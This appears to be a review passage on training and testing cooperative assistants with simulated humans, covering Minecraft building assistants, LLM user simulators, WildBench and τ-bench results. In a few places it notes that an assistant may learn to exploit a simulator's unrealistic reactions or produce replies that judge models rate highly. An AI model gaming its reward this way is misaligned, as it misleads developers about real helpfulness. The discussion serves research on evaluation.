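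The piKL models are therefore less accurate when the builder has help, which is the situation they are used to simulate when training an assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test a model that plans for its partner's actions. Such a model might predict people better, but it would also need a way to predict the assistant's actions.

### Testing every assistant with every human model

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the human models as training partners by training an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight. They then paired each assistant with each human model for 100 episodes on houses the assistants had not seen in training. They measured how much of the house each pair completed and how many place and break actions the human model took. A good assistant should reduce the number of these actions without leaving more of the house unfinished.

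The assistants trained with piKL models did best. When the human models built alone, the median across all eight was 241 actions. Assistants trained with piKL models lowered it to 176–182, those trained with clones to 190–204, the one trained with the AlphaZero model to 212, and the one trained with the PPO model to 227. The median share of the house completed was 84–89 percent with an assistant and 87 percent without one, so unfinished houses do not explain the reduction in actions.

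The median does not show how much the results depend on the test partner. Clones took the fewest actions and reward-trained models the most, so the median for every assistant came from tests with piKL models. This favors assistants trained with piKL models. The next table separates the results by type of test partner, averaging over the three clones and over the three piKL models.

| Assistant trained with | Actions by clones | Actions by piKL models | Actions by AlphaZero | Actions by PPO |
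|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 189 | 244 | 519 | 389 |
| PPO | 187 | 228 | 368 | 401 |
| AlphaZero | 183 | 214 | 346 | 434 |
| BC-alone | 166 | 207 | 462 | 537 |
| BC-with-assistant | 161 | 194 | 358 | 507 |
| BC-combined | 162 | 205 | 357 | 529 |
| piKL-alone | 173 | 185 | 319 | 444 |
| piKL-with-assistant | 159 | 180 | 316 | 429 |
| piKL-combined | 162 | 182 | 352 | 450 |

Assistants trained with piKL models did about as well as those trained with clones when the test partner was a clone, and better when the partner built faster. They reduced the number of actions the piKL models took by 24 to 26 percent, compared with 15 to 20 percent for assistants trained with clones. The piKL-trained assistants also did better with the AlphaZero model in most comparisons.

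People build at about the pace of the piKL models, so the tests with those models are probably the most relevant. But the clones and the piKL models all learned from the same five people. If those people had unusual habits, or if the models all missed something important about how people react to a machine, the cross-test could not reveal it.

The assistants trained with reward-only models gave the clones almost no help. The clones took nearly as many actions with these assistants as alone and completed about the same share of the house, roughly 67 percent. With assistants trained with clones or piKL models, the clones completed 74 to 76 percent.

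An assistant probably learns little about helping people from training with a fast, predictable builder. The PPO model finishes 79 percent of a house in three minutes, which leaves the assistant little time to work out the blueprint and contribute. The assistant may also learn to rely too much on the order in which blocks are placed. If a person then starts with a different wall, which the assistant has almost never seen, it might infer the wrong blueprint.

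No assistant reduced the number of actions the PPO model took, not even the one trained with it. The model took 389 actions alone and at least 401 with an assistant. Perhaps it built so quickly that the assistants' guesses came too late to help, and it then had to remove the wrong blocks they had placed.

It is less clear why assistants trained with piKL models helped fast builders more than assistants trained with clones did. A clone's actions may be less reliable evidence about the blueprint. Suppose an assistant estimates a 50 percent chance that a position needs a block, and the human model then places one there. If the model chooses correctly 90 percent of the time, whether or not the position needs a block, that estimate rises to 90 percent. If the model is right 70 percent of the time, the estimate rises only to 70 percent. An assistant trained with the less reliable model would wait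 for more evidence, even when a more careful builder had already made the goal clear.

Cross-entropy was a rough guide to which human models would train good assistants. The reward-trained models had the worst cross-entropy and trained the worst assistants. But each piKL model predicted people slightly worse than the clone it used as an anchor, yet trained a better assistant by the overall measure. BC-combined predicted people best of all, but its assistant did slightly worse by that measure than the one trained with BC-with-assistant, another clone.

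Small differences in these results may be due to chance. Laidlaw and colleagues report an average of 179 ± 11 actions in a separate test of their chosen assistant with piKL-combined. The three assistants trained with piKL models are therefore too close to rank with confidence. The researchers chose the one trained with piKL-combined because that model predicted people well, built at a similar pace to them and produced an assistant that worked with other human models.

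### A study with sixteen people

Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people to test the chosen assistant. Each person received a different house and built it five times: first for practice, then once each alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with a human expert. The order of these last four builds varied between participants because people get faster as they learn a house. Participants did not know what kind of assistant they had, and none of the assistants, including the human expert, had seen the house before.

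The researchers trained the imitation assistant much as developers train language models. They had BC-combined play 10,000 episodes, removed the blueprints from the records and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. They then trained this network further to imitate the human helper in their original recordings and selected the best of 540 combinations of settings. With the piKL-combined human model, the resulting assistant built only about 3 percent of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 241, while the AssistanceZero assistant built 26 percent and reduced them to 179.

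People also found the imitation-trained assistant much less useful. The table shows their average helpfulness ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, with 90 percent confidence intervals.

| Assistant | Helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Trained by imitation | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero, trained with piKL-combined | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

People needed significantly fewer place and break actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone (one-sided test, p < .05). The study doesn't report whether they also finished sooner. The human expert, who could not see the blueprint, was rated higher than the assistant, so more helpful assistance is possible without seeing it.

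Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one example, it had built the stone walls one block too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then helped remove the rest. It probably learned to do this during training because its human model also breaks misplaced blocks, so a broken block is evidence about the blueprint.

The study supports the complete method, which combines a piKL human model with AssistanceZero. It does not show how much the human model contributed, because people did not test assistants trained with the other seven human models. Comparing the AssistanceZero assistant with the imitation-trained one does not isolate the human model's effect either, because their whole training methods differed. The ranking of the human models is therefore based entirely on simulation.

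Sixteen people might also have been too few to confirm that ranking. In the cross-test, the piKL-combined human model took 250 actions alone, 204 with the assistant trained with BC-combined and 183 with the assistant trained with piKL-combined. The two assistants differed by 21 actions, less than a third of the 67 saved by the better one. Even with 56 people, Hu and colleagues found no clear difference in Hanabi between an agent trained with a plain clone and one whose human model used anchored search. A direct test in Minecraft would need more participants to build with assistants trained with a reward-only model, a clone and a piKL model.

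## Simulated users for training conversational assistants

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a blog post rarely describes the whole post at the start. They ask for a draft, then reveal more of what they want when they react to it. The assistant therefore has to work out a hidden goal, as in the Minecraft task. Developers usually train it with a user simulator, a language model that writes the user's messages.

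In May 2026, Suh and colleagues trained copies of one assistant with different user simulators and asked people to compare the resulting assistants. People noticed an improvement from training with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages, but not from training with a language model told to act like a user.

### The user as the whole environment

A conversation fits the assistance game with few changes. The hidden goal is the user's intent, z, such as "turn a web page into a PDF". Before its reply at turn t, the assistant sees oₜ, the conversation so far. It chooses a reply, aₜ, and the user writes the next message with probability

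π_H(uₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ, z).

The next observation, oₜ₊₁, is the old conversation plus these two messages. With the user simulator fixed, the assistant again faces a single-agent problem with a hidden goal.

When a clone predicts people badly in Overcooked, the pots and counters still work correctly, but in a conversation the user is the whole environment, so no other part of the simulation stays reliable. One real user in Suh and colleagues' data wanted a PDF of a website and received a list of steps. The user asked "Can you do that for me?", got an apology, and left. A simulated user that thanked the assistant and followed the steps would have taught it that the list was a good reply.

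### From restaurant bookings to role-play

Developers trained dialogue systems with simulated users long before language models could hold a conversation. Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, built six simulated users for a restaurant service. Each had a goal, such as finding a moderately priced Italian restaurant in the east of the city and booking a table for five. Some followed hand-written rules to choose among seven kinds of message, such as stating a type of restaurant or making a reservation. Others learned from recorded dialogues. The dialogue system earned 1 point for success and lost 1 for failure, and it lost another 0.1 for each extra turn.

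Hand-written rules work for a task with seven kinds of message, but nobody can list everything a person might say to a general chatbot. A large language model can generate the user's messages without such a list. In the most common method, the developer gives the model an intent and instructs it to play a user. This method requires no human data.

The model has usually been trained to be a helpful assistant, though, which affects how it plays a user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks and found that the simulators behaved more uniformly, cooperated more, and objected less often when something went wrong. Many simulators also continue conversations longer than real users do. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) found that real users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, averaged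 4.3 turns, while three kinds of prompted simulator averaged between 6.5 and 8.6. Adding a length limit to one of them reduced its average to 4.5.

The alternative is behavior cloning. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained language models on the users' side of WildChat to predict a user's next message from the conversation so far and a short summary of the user's intent. *ChatBench* (2025) did something similar with conversations from its own study, in which people used an AI system to answer multiple-choice questions.

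### Four user simulators for the same assistant

Suh and colleagues built all four of their simulators from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available model with 14 billion parameters. Three were role-players, which differed in their instructions and in where the first message came from:

- The plain role-player wrote every message itself. Its instructions told it to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and avoid effort.
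- The second role-player had the same instructions, but each conversation opened with a real user's first message from WildChat.
- The third also opened with a real message and received a randomly chosen persona. Some personas were impatient, some typed carelessly and some asked for things the assistant could not do.

The fourth simulator was fine-tuned, or trained further, on about 269,000 WildChat conversations to predict what users would write and when they would leave. During the assistant's training, the simulator's conversations also opened with real first messages. The simulator tended to repeat itself, much as the Overcooked clones sometimes got stuck, so whenever it repeated its previous message, Suh and colleagues regenerated the message with more randomness.

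The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a much smaller model. Its conversations had up to five user messages, as do 91 percent of those in WildChat. Two other language models scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on how well the assistant met the user's intent, how useful it was and how clearly it wrote. The judges saw the intent, which the assistant did not. The reward was the average of their scores.

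Training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method related to PPO. For each starting point, the assistant held five conversations with the same simulator. GRPO then made the assistant's replies more likely if their conversation scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below. The training runs differed only in the simulator, and each took about three days and 100,000 simulated conversations.

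### What 283 people preferred

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people through Prolific for the user study. Each participant chose a topic for a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, and worked on it with two anonymous assistants for at least five turns. Both assistants answered every message, side by side. The participant picked the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply.

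The study compared three assistants: the original, one trained with the plain role-player, and one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. At least 90 people compared each pair. With ties counted as half a win, the role-play-trained assistant won 50.6 percent of comparisons with the original (95 percent confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9). The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 percent against the original (54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3 percent against the role-play-trained one (53.4 to 61.1).

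The advantage is statistically clear but modest, since people still preferred the role-play-trained assistant about four times in ten. They often described the better assistant's writing as personal and attentive to what they had said earlier, though some found it too long or too literary when they wanted something brief. People liked that the role-play-trained assistant gave complete drafts, but often called the drafts stiff and full of bullet points.

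The study cannot separate the benefit of real opening messages from that of fine-tuning, because the plain role-player differed from the fine-tuned simulator in both its opening messages and its later ones. People also judged single replies in a shared conversation. If one assistant asked a useful question and the participant chose that reply, both assistants saw the answer and could use it in the next turn. The design therefore gives an assistant little credit for questions that help later, and it doesn't show which assistant would have led to a better finished text.

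### Results on WildBench

Suh and colleagues compared more assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult tasks from WildChat conversations left out of training. Each task supplies a conversation up to the user's latest message, and the assistant writes one reply. Three language models not used in training judged by majority vote whether the reply met each of about 11 requirements for that task. An assistant won a comparison if its reply met more requirements than the other's. The last row of the table shows an assistant trained without a user simulator.

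| Assistant trained with | Requirements met | Wins against untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins against untrained assistant, user study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 51.1% | – | – |
| Plain role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player, real first messages | 56.6% | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-player, real first messages and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |
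| Single replies to real conversations | 61.0% | 67.9% | Not tested |

Real first messages account for 3.0 of the 7.9 points between the plain role-player and the fine-tuned simulator. Personas added about one point, and the fine-tuned simulator was still 3.8 points ahead of the best role-player. Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant of this size with each simulator, so the margins of error don't include differences between training runs. The ranking was the same with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, so it is less likely to be the result of a lucky run.

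The fine-tuned simulator has an advantage on WildBench because it learned from users of the same website that WildBench's requests come from. This may partly explain why the assistant trained with it had a larger lead on WildBench than with people recruited elsewhere.

The gains also depended on the kind of task. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the one trained with role-play, and 10.2 points more in editing. The two assistants did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those subjects depends mostly on solving the problem correctly, which practice with users does little to teach. The user study covered only writing, where the gains on WildBench were among the largest, so people might notice less improvement in other tasks.

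The assistant in the last row was trained by writing single replies to real conversations from WildChat, with the same judges scoring each reply. It did about as well on WildBench as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3 percent of their comparisons. WildBench suits this method because it also tests single replies to existing conversations. In longer simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored higher, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. Nobody has asked people to compare the two assistants, so it remains unclear how much a simulator adds to training on real conversations.

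### Pairing each assistant with other simulators

An assistant can also learn tricks that work only with the simulator it was trained with. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) describes a check for this from 2005, in which developers test each trained system with every available simulator. When *ConvLab-3* (2022) used the check, a system trained with a rule-based simulator did best only with that simulator.

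Suh and colleagues ran a cross-test like the one Laidlaw and colleagues ran in Minecraft. They added a fifth simulator that they had not used to train the assistants. It was trained on later WildChat conversations with different versions of ChatGPT. The table gives the average reward on a scale from 0 to 100. Some simulated users are easier to satisfy than others, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

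| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with plain role-player | Trained with role-player, real first messages | Trained with role-player, personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player, real first messages | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player, personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
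| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Later fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator had the highest score in every row, even with role-players it had not trained with. It beat the assistant trained with the plain role-player by only 0.2 points when both were tested with that role-player, but by 9.8 points when both were tested with the later fine-tuned simulator. A developer who tested only with the plain role-player would have concluded that the two assistants were equally good.

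Suh and colleagues propose cross-tests as a cheap substitute for a study with people. In this case the cross-test ranked the assistants in a plausible order but exaggerated the benefits of training. The assistant trained with role-play scored about 12 points more than the untrained one with both fine-tuned simulators, yet people did not prefer it. The reward came from language models, so the assistant may have learned to produce responses that those models rate highly.

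When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the gap between the assistants also widened in longer conversations. Both the assistant trained with that simulator and the one trained with the second role-player scored lower as conversations got longer, but the role-play-trained assistant declined faster. When the second role-player played the user, the scores and the gap stayed roughly flat. Suh and colleagues attribute the faster decline to distribution shift, because the role-play-trained assistant had not been trained on such difficult follow-ups and each weak reply led to a harder situation.

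Some of the widening could instead come from satisfied users leaving early, which would leave more of the difficult requests in the longer conversations. Each turn's score is an average over conversations of that length, so the scores for later turns would reflect those harder requests. In the user study, the better assistant's win rate also tended to rise in later turns, but the estimates for individual turns are imprecise.

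### Why a larger role-player did not help

Suh and colleagues found that using a more capable language model to role-play the user did not significantly change the trained assistant's performance. When they replaced the model behind their best role-player with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the assistants met 57.5 and 59.2 percent of the WildBench requirements, compared with 57.7 percent before. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7, 61.5 and 64.8 percent, and the largest simulator produced a significantly better assistant than the other two.

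Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger role-playing model writes more fluently but not more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model learns more about how people write. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) supports the claim about role-playing models. It used a language model to judge how human-like simulated users were, and found that GPT-5 and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters did not do much better than an 8-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to simulate users.

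The evidence for the second half is less consistent. Perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, measures how uncertain a model is about the next word or word fragment. A perplexity of 4 is like guessing between four equally likely options. Perplexity fell from 4.85 to 4.22 between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter simulators, but the assistants trained with them hardly differed. At 32 billion parameters it fell only slightly further, to 4.01, yet the assistant improved by 3.3 points. Larger simulators did predict people better, but the size of that improvement did not closely track how much more helpful the assistants became.

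Other measures of fidelity were no more consistently related to the quality of the assistants. Simulators tended to produce better assistants when their messages were closer to real ones in meaning and length, or when they ended conversations at the right time. Matching people's capitalization or average word length made no visible difference.

### A role-playing user that did help

M R, Cherep and colleagues (October 2026) found in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* that training an assistant with a prompted simulator can help real people. They trained the assistant to ask questions before it requests a picture from an image generator. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details, and turned the rest into a short request. The simulated user was a language model that could see the full description but was told to reveal only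 what the assistant asked about.

The reward was the share of hidden details, those left out of the request, that appeared in the assistant's final description. A question therefore earned reward only if its answer improved the description. When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share it recovered from 28 to 78 percent. With no questions allowed, the trained assistant recovered about 14 percent and the untrained one about 15 percent, so the improvement came from better questions, not better guesses.

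M R and colleagues then asked 76 people to recreate photographs with the trained and untrained assistants, answering questions for as long as they liked. The final description and the picture both moved closer to the original with the trained assistant, by about twice as much as with the untrained one. With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, although the questions and answers were longer. A computer estimated the similarity to the original, and its estimates may not match how satisfied people were.

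This result seems to conflict with that of Suh and colleagues, whose plain role-player brought no benefit that people noticed. The difference probably comes from what the simulated user had to do. In the picture task, it only had to answer questions correctly from a text, much like the participants, who could look at the photograph throughout. In a writing task, a simulated user also has to react to drafts, change the request and decide when the result is good enough, so its unrealistic habits have more chances to mislead the assistant. But M R and colleagues did not train an assistant with a fine-tuned simulator, which might have worked better still.

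One attempt at realism used a simulated user who could lose patience and stop answering. When tested with an impatient user, an assistant trained with this simulated user recovered 66 percent of the hidden details, while one trained with a patient user recovered 69 percent. Unlike the impatient simulated user, real participants stopped sooner when the questions were better, perhaps because they felt they had already said what mattered.

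### How large is the advantage of fine-tuning?

Two other papers from October 2026 also support using simulators that learned from people, though both tested the resulting assistants only with automated methods. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained agents in eight environments with either GPT-5.5 as the user or a 9-billion-parameter simulator trained on human conversations and 13 realistic behaviors. The agents trained with the smaller simulator did better with all nine simulated users in the test.

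In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller advantage from fine-tuning the simulator. Their assistant started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Suh and colleagues used for their smaller assistant, and all its practice conversations opened with real messages. After training with a prompted simulator, it met 39.8 percent of the WildBench requirements, up from 28.8 percent. Training with a fine-tuned simulator instead brought it to 40.6 percent, a lead of 0.8 points. In Suh and colleagues' closest comparison, the lead was 5.1 points.

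Naous and colleagues call their findings consistent with the earlier study. The difference they found is in the same direction, but it is small enough that it could easily come from chance. Their simulators had only 4 billion parameters, and their judge scored every reply instead of the whole conversation. Scoring every reply may make an assistant less dependent on what the simulated user does later, although neither study tested this.

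They also trained simulators to write a private opinion of each reply, including a rating from 1 to 5, before answering. Using these ratings as the reward cut the computation for training by more than half, and the assistant met 41.4 percent of the requirements. The simulator then supplies both the environment and the reward, so an error in how it judges replies could affect the assistant through both.

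### When the assistant changes and the simulator does not

A fine-tuned simulator learns how people respond to a particular assistant. Suh and colleagues trained theirs on people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. As they trained their own assistant, it began to write differently from those models, so the simulator had to answer replies unlike any in its data. Suh and colleagues warn that the assistant might learn to exploit the simulator's unrealistic reactions.

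The cross-test with the later simulator is partly reassuring, since its users had been talking to other models. But both simulators were built with the same method and data from the same website, and neither was trained on people's responses to the new assistant. The user study provides better evidence that the problem had not become serious, at least for a small assistant after about 300 training steps. A more capable assistant trained for longer would have more opportunity to find the simulator's weak points.

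Suh and colleagues propose starting each practice session partway through a real conversation and simulating only the next few messages, so that errors have less time to accumulate. However, a short session may end before the benefit of a good question appears. An assistant that asks what a blog post is for may need several more turns before the answer improves the draft. If the session ends before then, training will favor an assistant that writes the draft without asking.

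## Testing assistants with stand-ins for people

Developers also use human models to choose between finished assistants, because they cannot run a new study with people for every version. A human model used this way has to rank the assistants in the same order as tests with people would, even if its scores are too high or too low. If people score 60 points with assistant A and 50 with assistant B, a human model that scores 75 with A and 65 with B leads to the right choice. A model that scores 62 with A and 66 with B is closer to the human scores on average, but it leads the developer to pick B, the worse assistant.

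Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, distinguish simulators for training assistants, which should act as real users do, from simulators for testing them, which should predict how well an assistant will do with real users. In their experiment, based on five collections of recorded dialogues, one simulator's actions resembled those of the reference users more closely than another's did, yet its success rate was off by 80 percentage points and the other's by only 20. Bernard and Balog calculated success with a formula that used invented values for users' patience and attitude, so the experiment shows that the two aims can conflict, but not how often they do with real users.

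### Why a familiar test partner flatters an assistant

An assistant adapts to the quirks of its training partner, so testing it with that partner overstates its skill. Testing it with a similar model, such as the 2019 human proxy, also overstates its skill, though less, because models built with the same method from the same data share many quirks. Such a test also distorts comparisons, since it raises the score of the assistant whose training partner resembles the test partner but not the scores of other assistants.

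Knott, Carroll and colleagues saw signs of this in Overcooked (*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, 2021). They trained some assistants with 20 clones of human players and others with 10 clones and 10 planners, hand-written programs that choose a task, such as fetching an onion, and then work out a route. They then tested the assistants with 20 new partners, also half clones and half planners. The assistants trained with the mixture scored clearly higher with these partners, but about the same as the others in separate tests of particular situations. Knott and colleagues think the mix of test partners favored these assistants. The higher score came entirely from one of the four kitchens, though, so there may be another explanation.

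### Unit tests for single situations

In software engineering, a unit test runs a small part of a program on an input with a known correct output. Knott and colleagues wrote similar tests for Overcooked. Each test puts the assistant in a situation where the right response is obvious. The table gives some examples.

| Situation | Correct response |
|---|---|
| A finished soup is standing on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
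| The assistant is holding the wrong object | Put it down |
| Both players hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put it down |
| The assistant is in the way of a partner who insists on delivering a soup | Move aside |
| The partner has stopped moving | Take over the partner's tasks |

The last test requires memory, because at any moment a partner who has left the keyboard looks the same as one who has briefly paused. Knott and colleagues made several versions of each test, with the players and objects in slightly different places, because a trained network may pass one version and fail another. The score is the share of trials in which the assistant responds correctly.

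None of the trained assistants scored above 65 percent, although the most capable version of the planner passed 86 percent of the tests with unusual kitchen states, 95 percent of those with unusual partners and 75 percent of those that required memory.

Players with similar average scores differed widely in how they handled unusual situations. When Knott and colleagues tested the human models themselves, the best clones averaged 71.8 points with the 20 test partners, and planners fitted to human play averaged 77.7. But in unusual kitchen states, the clones passed 21 percent of the tests and the planners passed 81 percent.

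A developer who looked only at the average score would also have abandoned a useful change. When the researchers started each training game from a situation in recordings of humans, the assistants generally passed more unit tests. But the average score with the test partners stayed the same for assistants trained with clones and fell for those trained with planners.

Games with people would not easily have revealed this either. In preliminary trials, Knott and colleagues found that human behavior varied so much that they would have needed a huge sample to see differences between assistants. A situation that comes up once in a thousand games will probably not occur in a study with sixty people, but will occur regularly once an assistant has many users.

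Unit tests cover only what their designers think of. Knott and colleagues found more cases by playing with their agents and making odd moves, but they left out situations where several responses would be reasonable. The total score also isn't weighted by how often each situation arises. Unit tests are therefore better at exposing weaknesses than at predicting which assistant people would do best with.

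### Test partners that need different help

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to choose test partners for ranking assistants. The researchers first train many candidate partners, which earn the usual points for soup and a bonus or penalty for certain events, such as picking up a dish. Keeping the usual points discourages the partners from sabotaging the game. The researchers also train a best response to each candidate.

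The next step is to look for a group of candidate partners to whom the assistant's best responses differ, because partners that behave differently may still need the same help. A partner who stands in a corner and one who wanders around without touching anything both need an assistant that cooks alone, so testing with both would count the same skill twice.

To compare best responses, Wang and colleagues describe each one with a list of numbers, θ, that records how often each event happened in its games. The similarity of two best responses is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, θᵢ · θⱼ. These similarities form a table, K, and the group's diversity is its determinant, det(K). For two lists scaled to length 1,

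det(K) = 1 − (θ₁ · θ₂)².

For two partners, the determinant of the similarity matrix is 1 if their best responses have no events in common, 0.36 if the similarity is 0.8, and 0 if the responses are identical. The method draws many groups of partners at random, favoring those with a high determinant, and keeps the most diverse group. It also adds earlier checkpoints of the chosen partners, which score about half as much, so the test includes less skilled players.

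Some partners are better cooks than others, so Wang and colleagues divide the assistant's score with each partner by the score of that partner's best response. An assistant that scores 60 where 80 is possible gets 0.75, while one that scores 120 where 240 is possible gets 0.5. The final result is the average of the middle half of these ratios, which limits the effect of flukes but leaves out the partners with whom the assistant does worst, so a developer should also look at the spread.

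Wang and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with those from games with people. Besides self-play, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) and Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), they tested MEP, which rewards training partners for being varied, and COLE, which trains an assistant with a changing population. The table gives each method's rank in two kitchens. The last column is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated.

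| Kitchen and test partner | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring, people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring, human proxy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring, self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit, people | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
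| Counter Circuit, ZSC-Eval | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Counter Circuit, human proxy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Counter Circuit, self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

Self-play ranked last with every kind of test partner, but the order of the better methods, which are the ones a developer would be choosing between, varied with the partner. In Counter Circuit, COLE ranked first with self-play agents as partners but fourth with people.

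The human proxy did as well as ZSC-Eval in Coordination Ring, so ZSC-Eval's advantage over it comes entirely from Counter Circuit. Clones had been poor models of people in that kitchen in 2019, which may be why tests with the proxy gave misleading results there. But proxy tests can identify the best assistant, and the cross-environment agent CECP came first with both proxies and people. Five methods in two kitchens are too few to show how often tests with either kind of partner would give the right result.

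ZSC-Eval may also favor HSP, one of the methods it tests, because both use partners that earn random rewards for events. In Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval ranked HSP one place higher than people did. But the human proxy did too, so this is not clear evidence of favoritism.

Good test partners are of little use if the task is too easy. In the Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages kitchens, even self-play agents did well with unfamiliar partners, and the methods were hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues saw larger differences between methods in kitchens that required more interaction or offered several recipes.

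### Simulated customers compared with 451 people

Simulated users in conversations also need to be checked against people. In March 2026, Zhou, Sun and colleagues reran the customer-service benchmark τ-bench with human customers for *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. The benchmark normally has a language model play a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight or return a purchase. The agent being tested can look up and change records but has to follow the company's policies. It succeeds if the database ends up in the expected state.

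Zhou and colleagues gave the customers' instructions to 451 people, and three people attempted each of the 165 tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The researchers then compared these conversations with those of 31 simulators, using the User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of six scores:

- Communication style covers features such as politeness and the length of messages.
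- Information pattern covers how much the customer reveals and how early.
- Clarification covers questions, pushback and expressions of certainty or doubt.
- Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan.
- Outcome calibration compares how often the agent succeeds with the simulator and with people.
- Evaluation compares the simulator's ratings of the agent with people's.

Each of the first four scores averages several measurements. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

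100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages, compared with 15.3 percent of people's, and scored 48. Only 1.0 percent of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0 percent of people's, and it scored 7.

For outcome calibration, Zhou and colleagues divide the tasks into five groups by difficulty and average the gap between the two success rates across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. This average is the outcome error, and the index uses 100 × (1 − outcome error). The next table shows the results for four simulators, and its first row compares the groups of people with one another.

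| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Evaluation | Outcome error | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

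DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, but it was still well below the human index. Claude-3.7-Sonnet scored much lower than DeepSeek-V3.1, but its outcome error was as small as the error between groups of people, so it would have been the better choice for predicting this agent's success rate. The index's components are therefore more useful than the index itself to a developer who needs a simulator for one purpose.

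### How cooperative customers raise success rates

The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in as many as 77.8 percent with simulators. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulated customers who volunteer information, tolerate mistakes and rarely get frustrated.

In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. The human customer gave only a name and ZIP code when asked for identification, had to repeat them after an error, and was unsure which order to return. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, explained everything in full sentences and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent pointed out that a reservation was for the wrong trip. The human customer repeated that it was the wrong reservation, but GPT-4o apologized and asked the agent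 to add three bags to it anyway.

A simulator whose customers are more cooperative than real people can change how agents rank, because cooperation helps most when an agent is bad at obtaining missing information. Suppose agent A completes 80 percent of tasks when the customer gives full details and 50 percent otherwise, while agent B completes 75 and 65 percent. With a simulator that gives full details 90 percent of the time, A leads by 77 to 74 percent. With people who give them 40 percent of the time, B leads by 69 to 62 percent.

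It is unknown whether such reversals happen on τ-bench, because people talked to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Gemini-3.1-Pro as the agent, and the order of five simulators stayed largely the same. This suggests the index doesn't depend heavily on the agent, but it doesn't show that simulators rank agents correctly.

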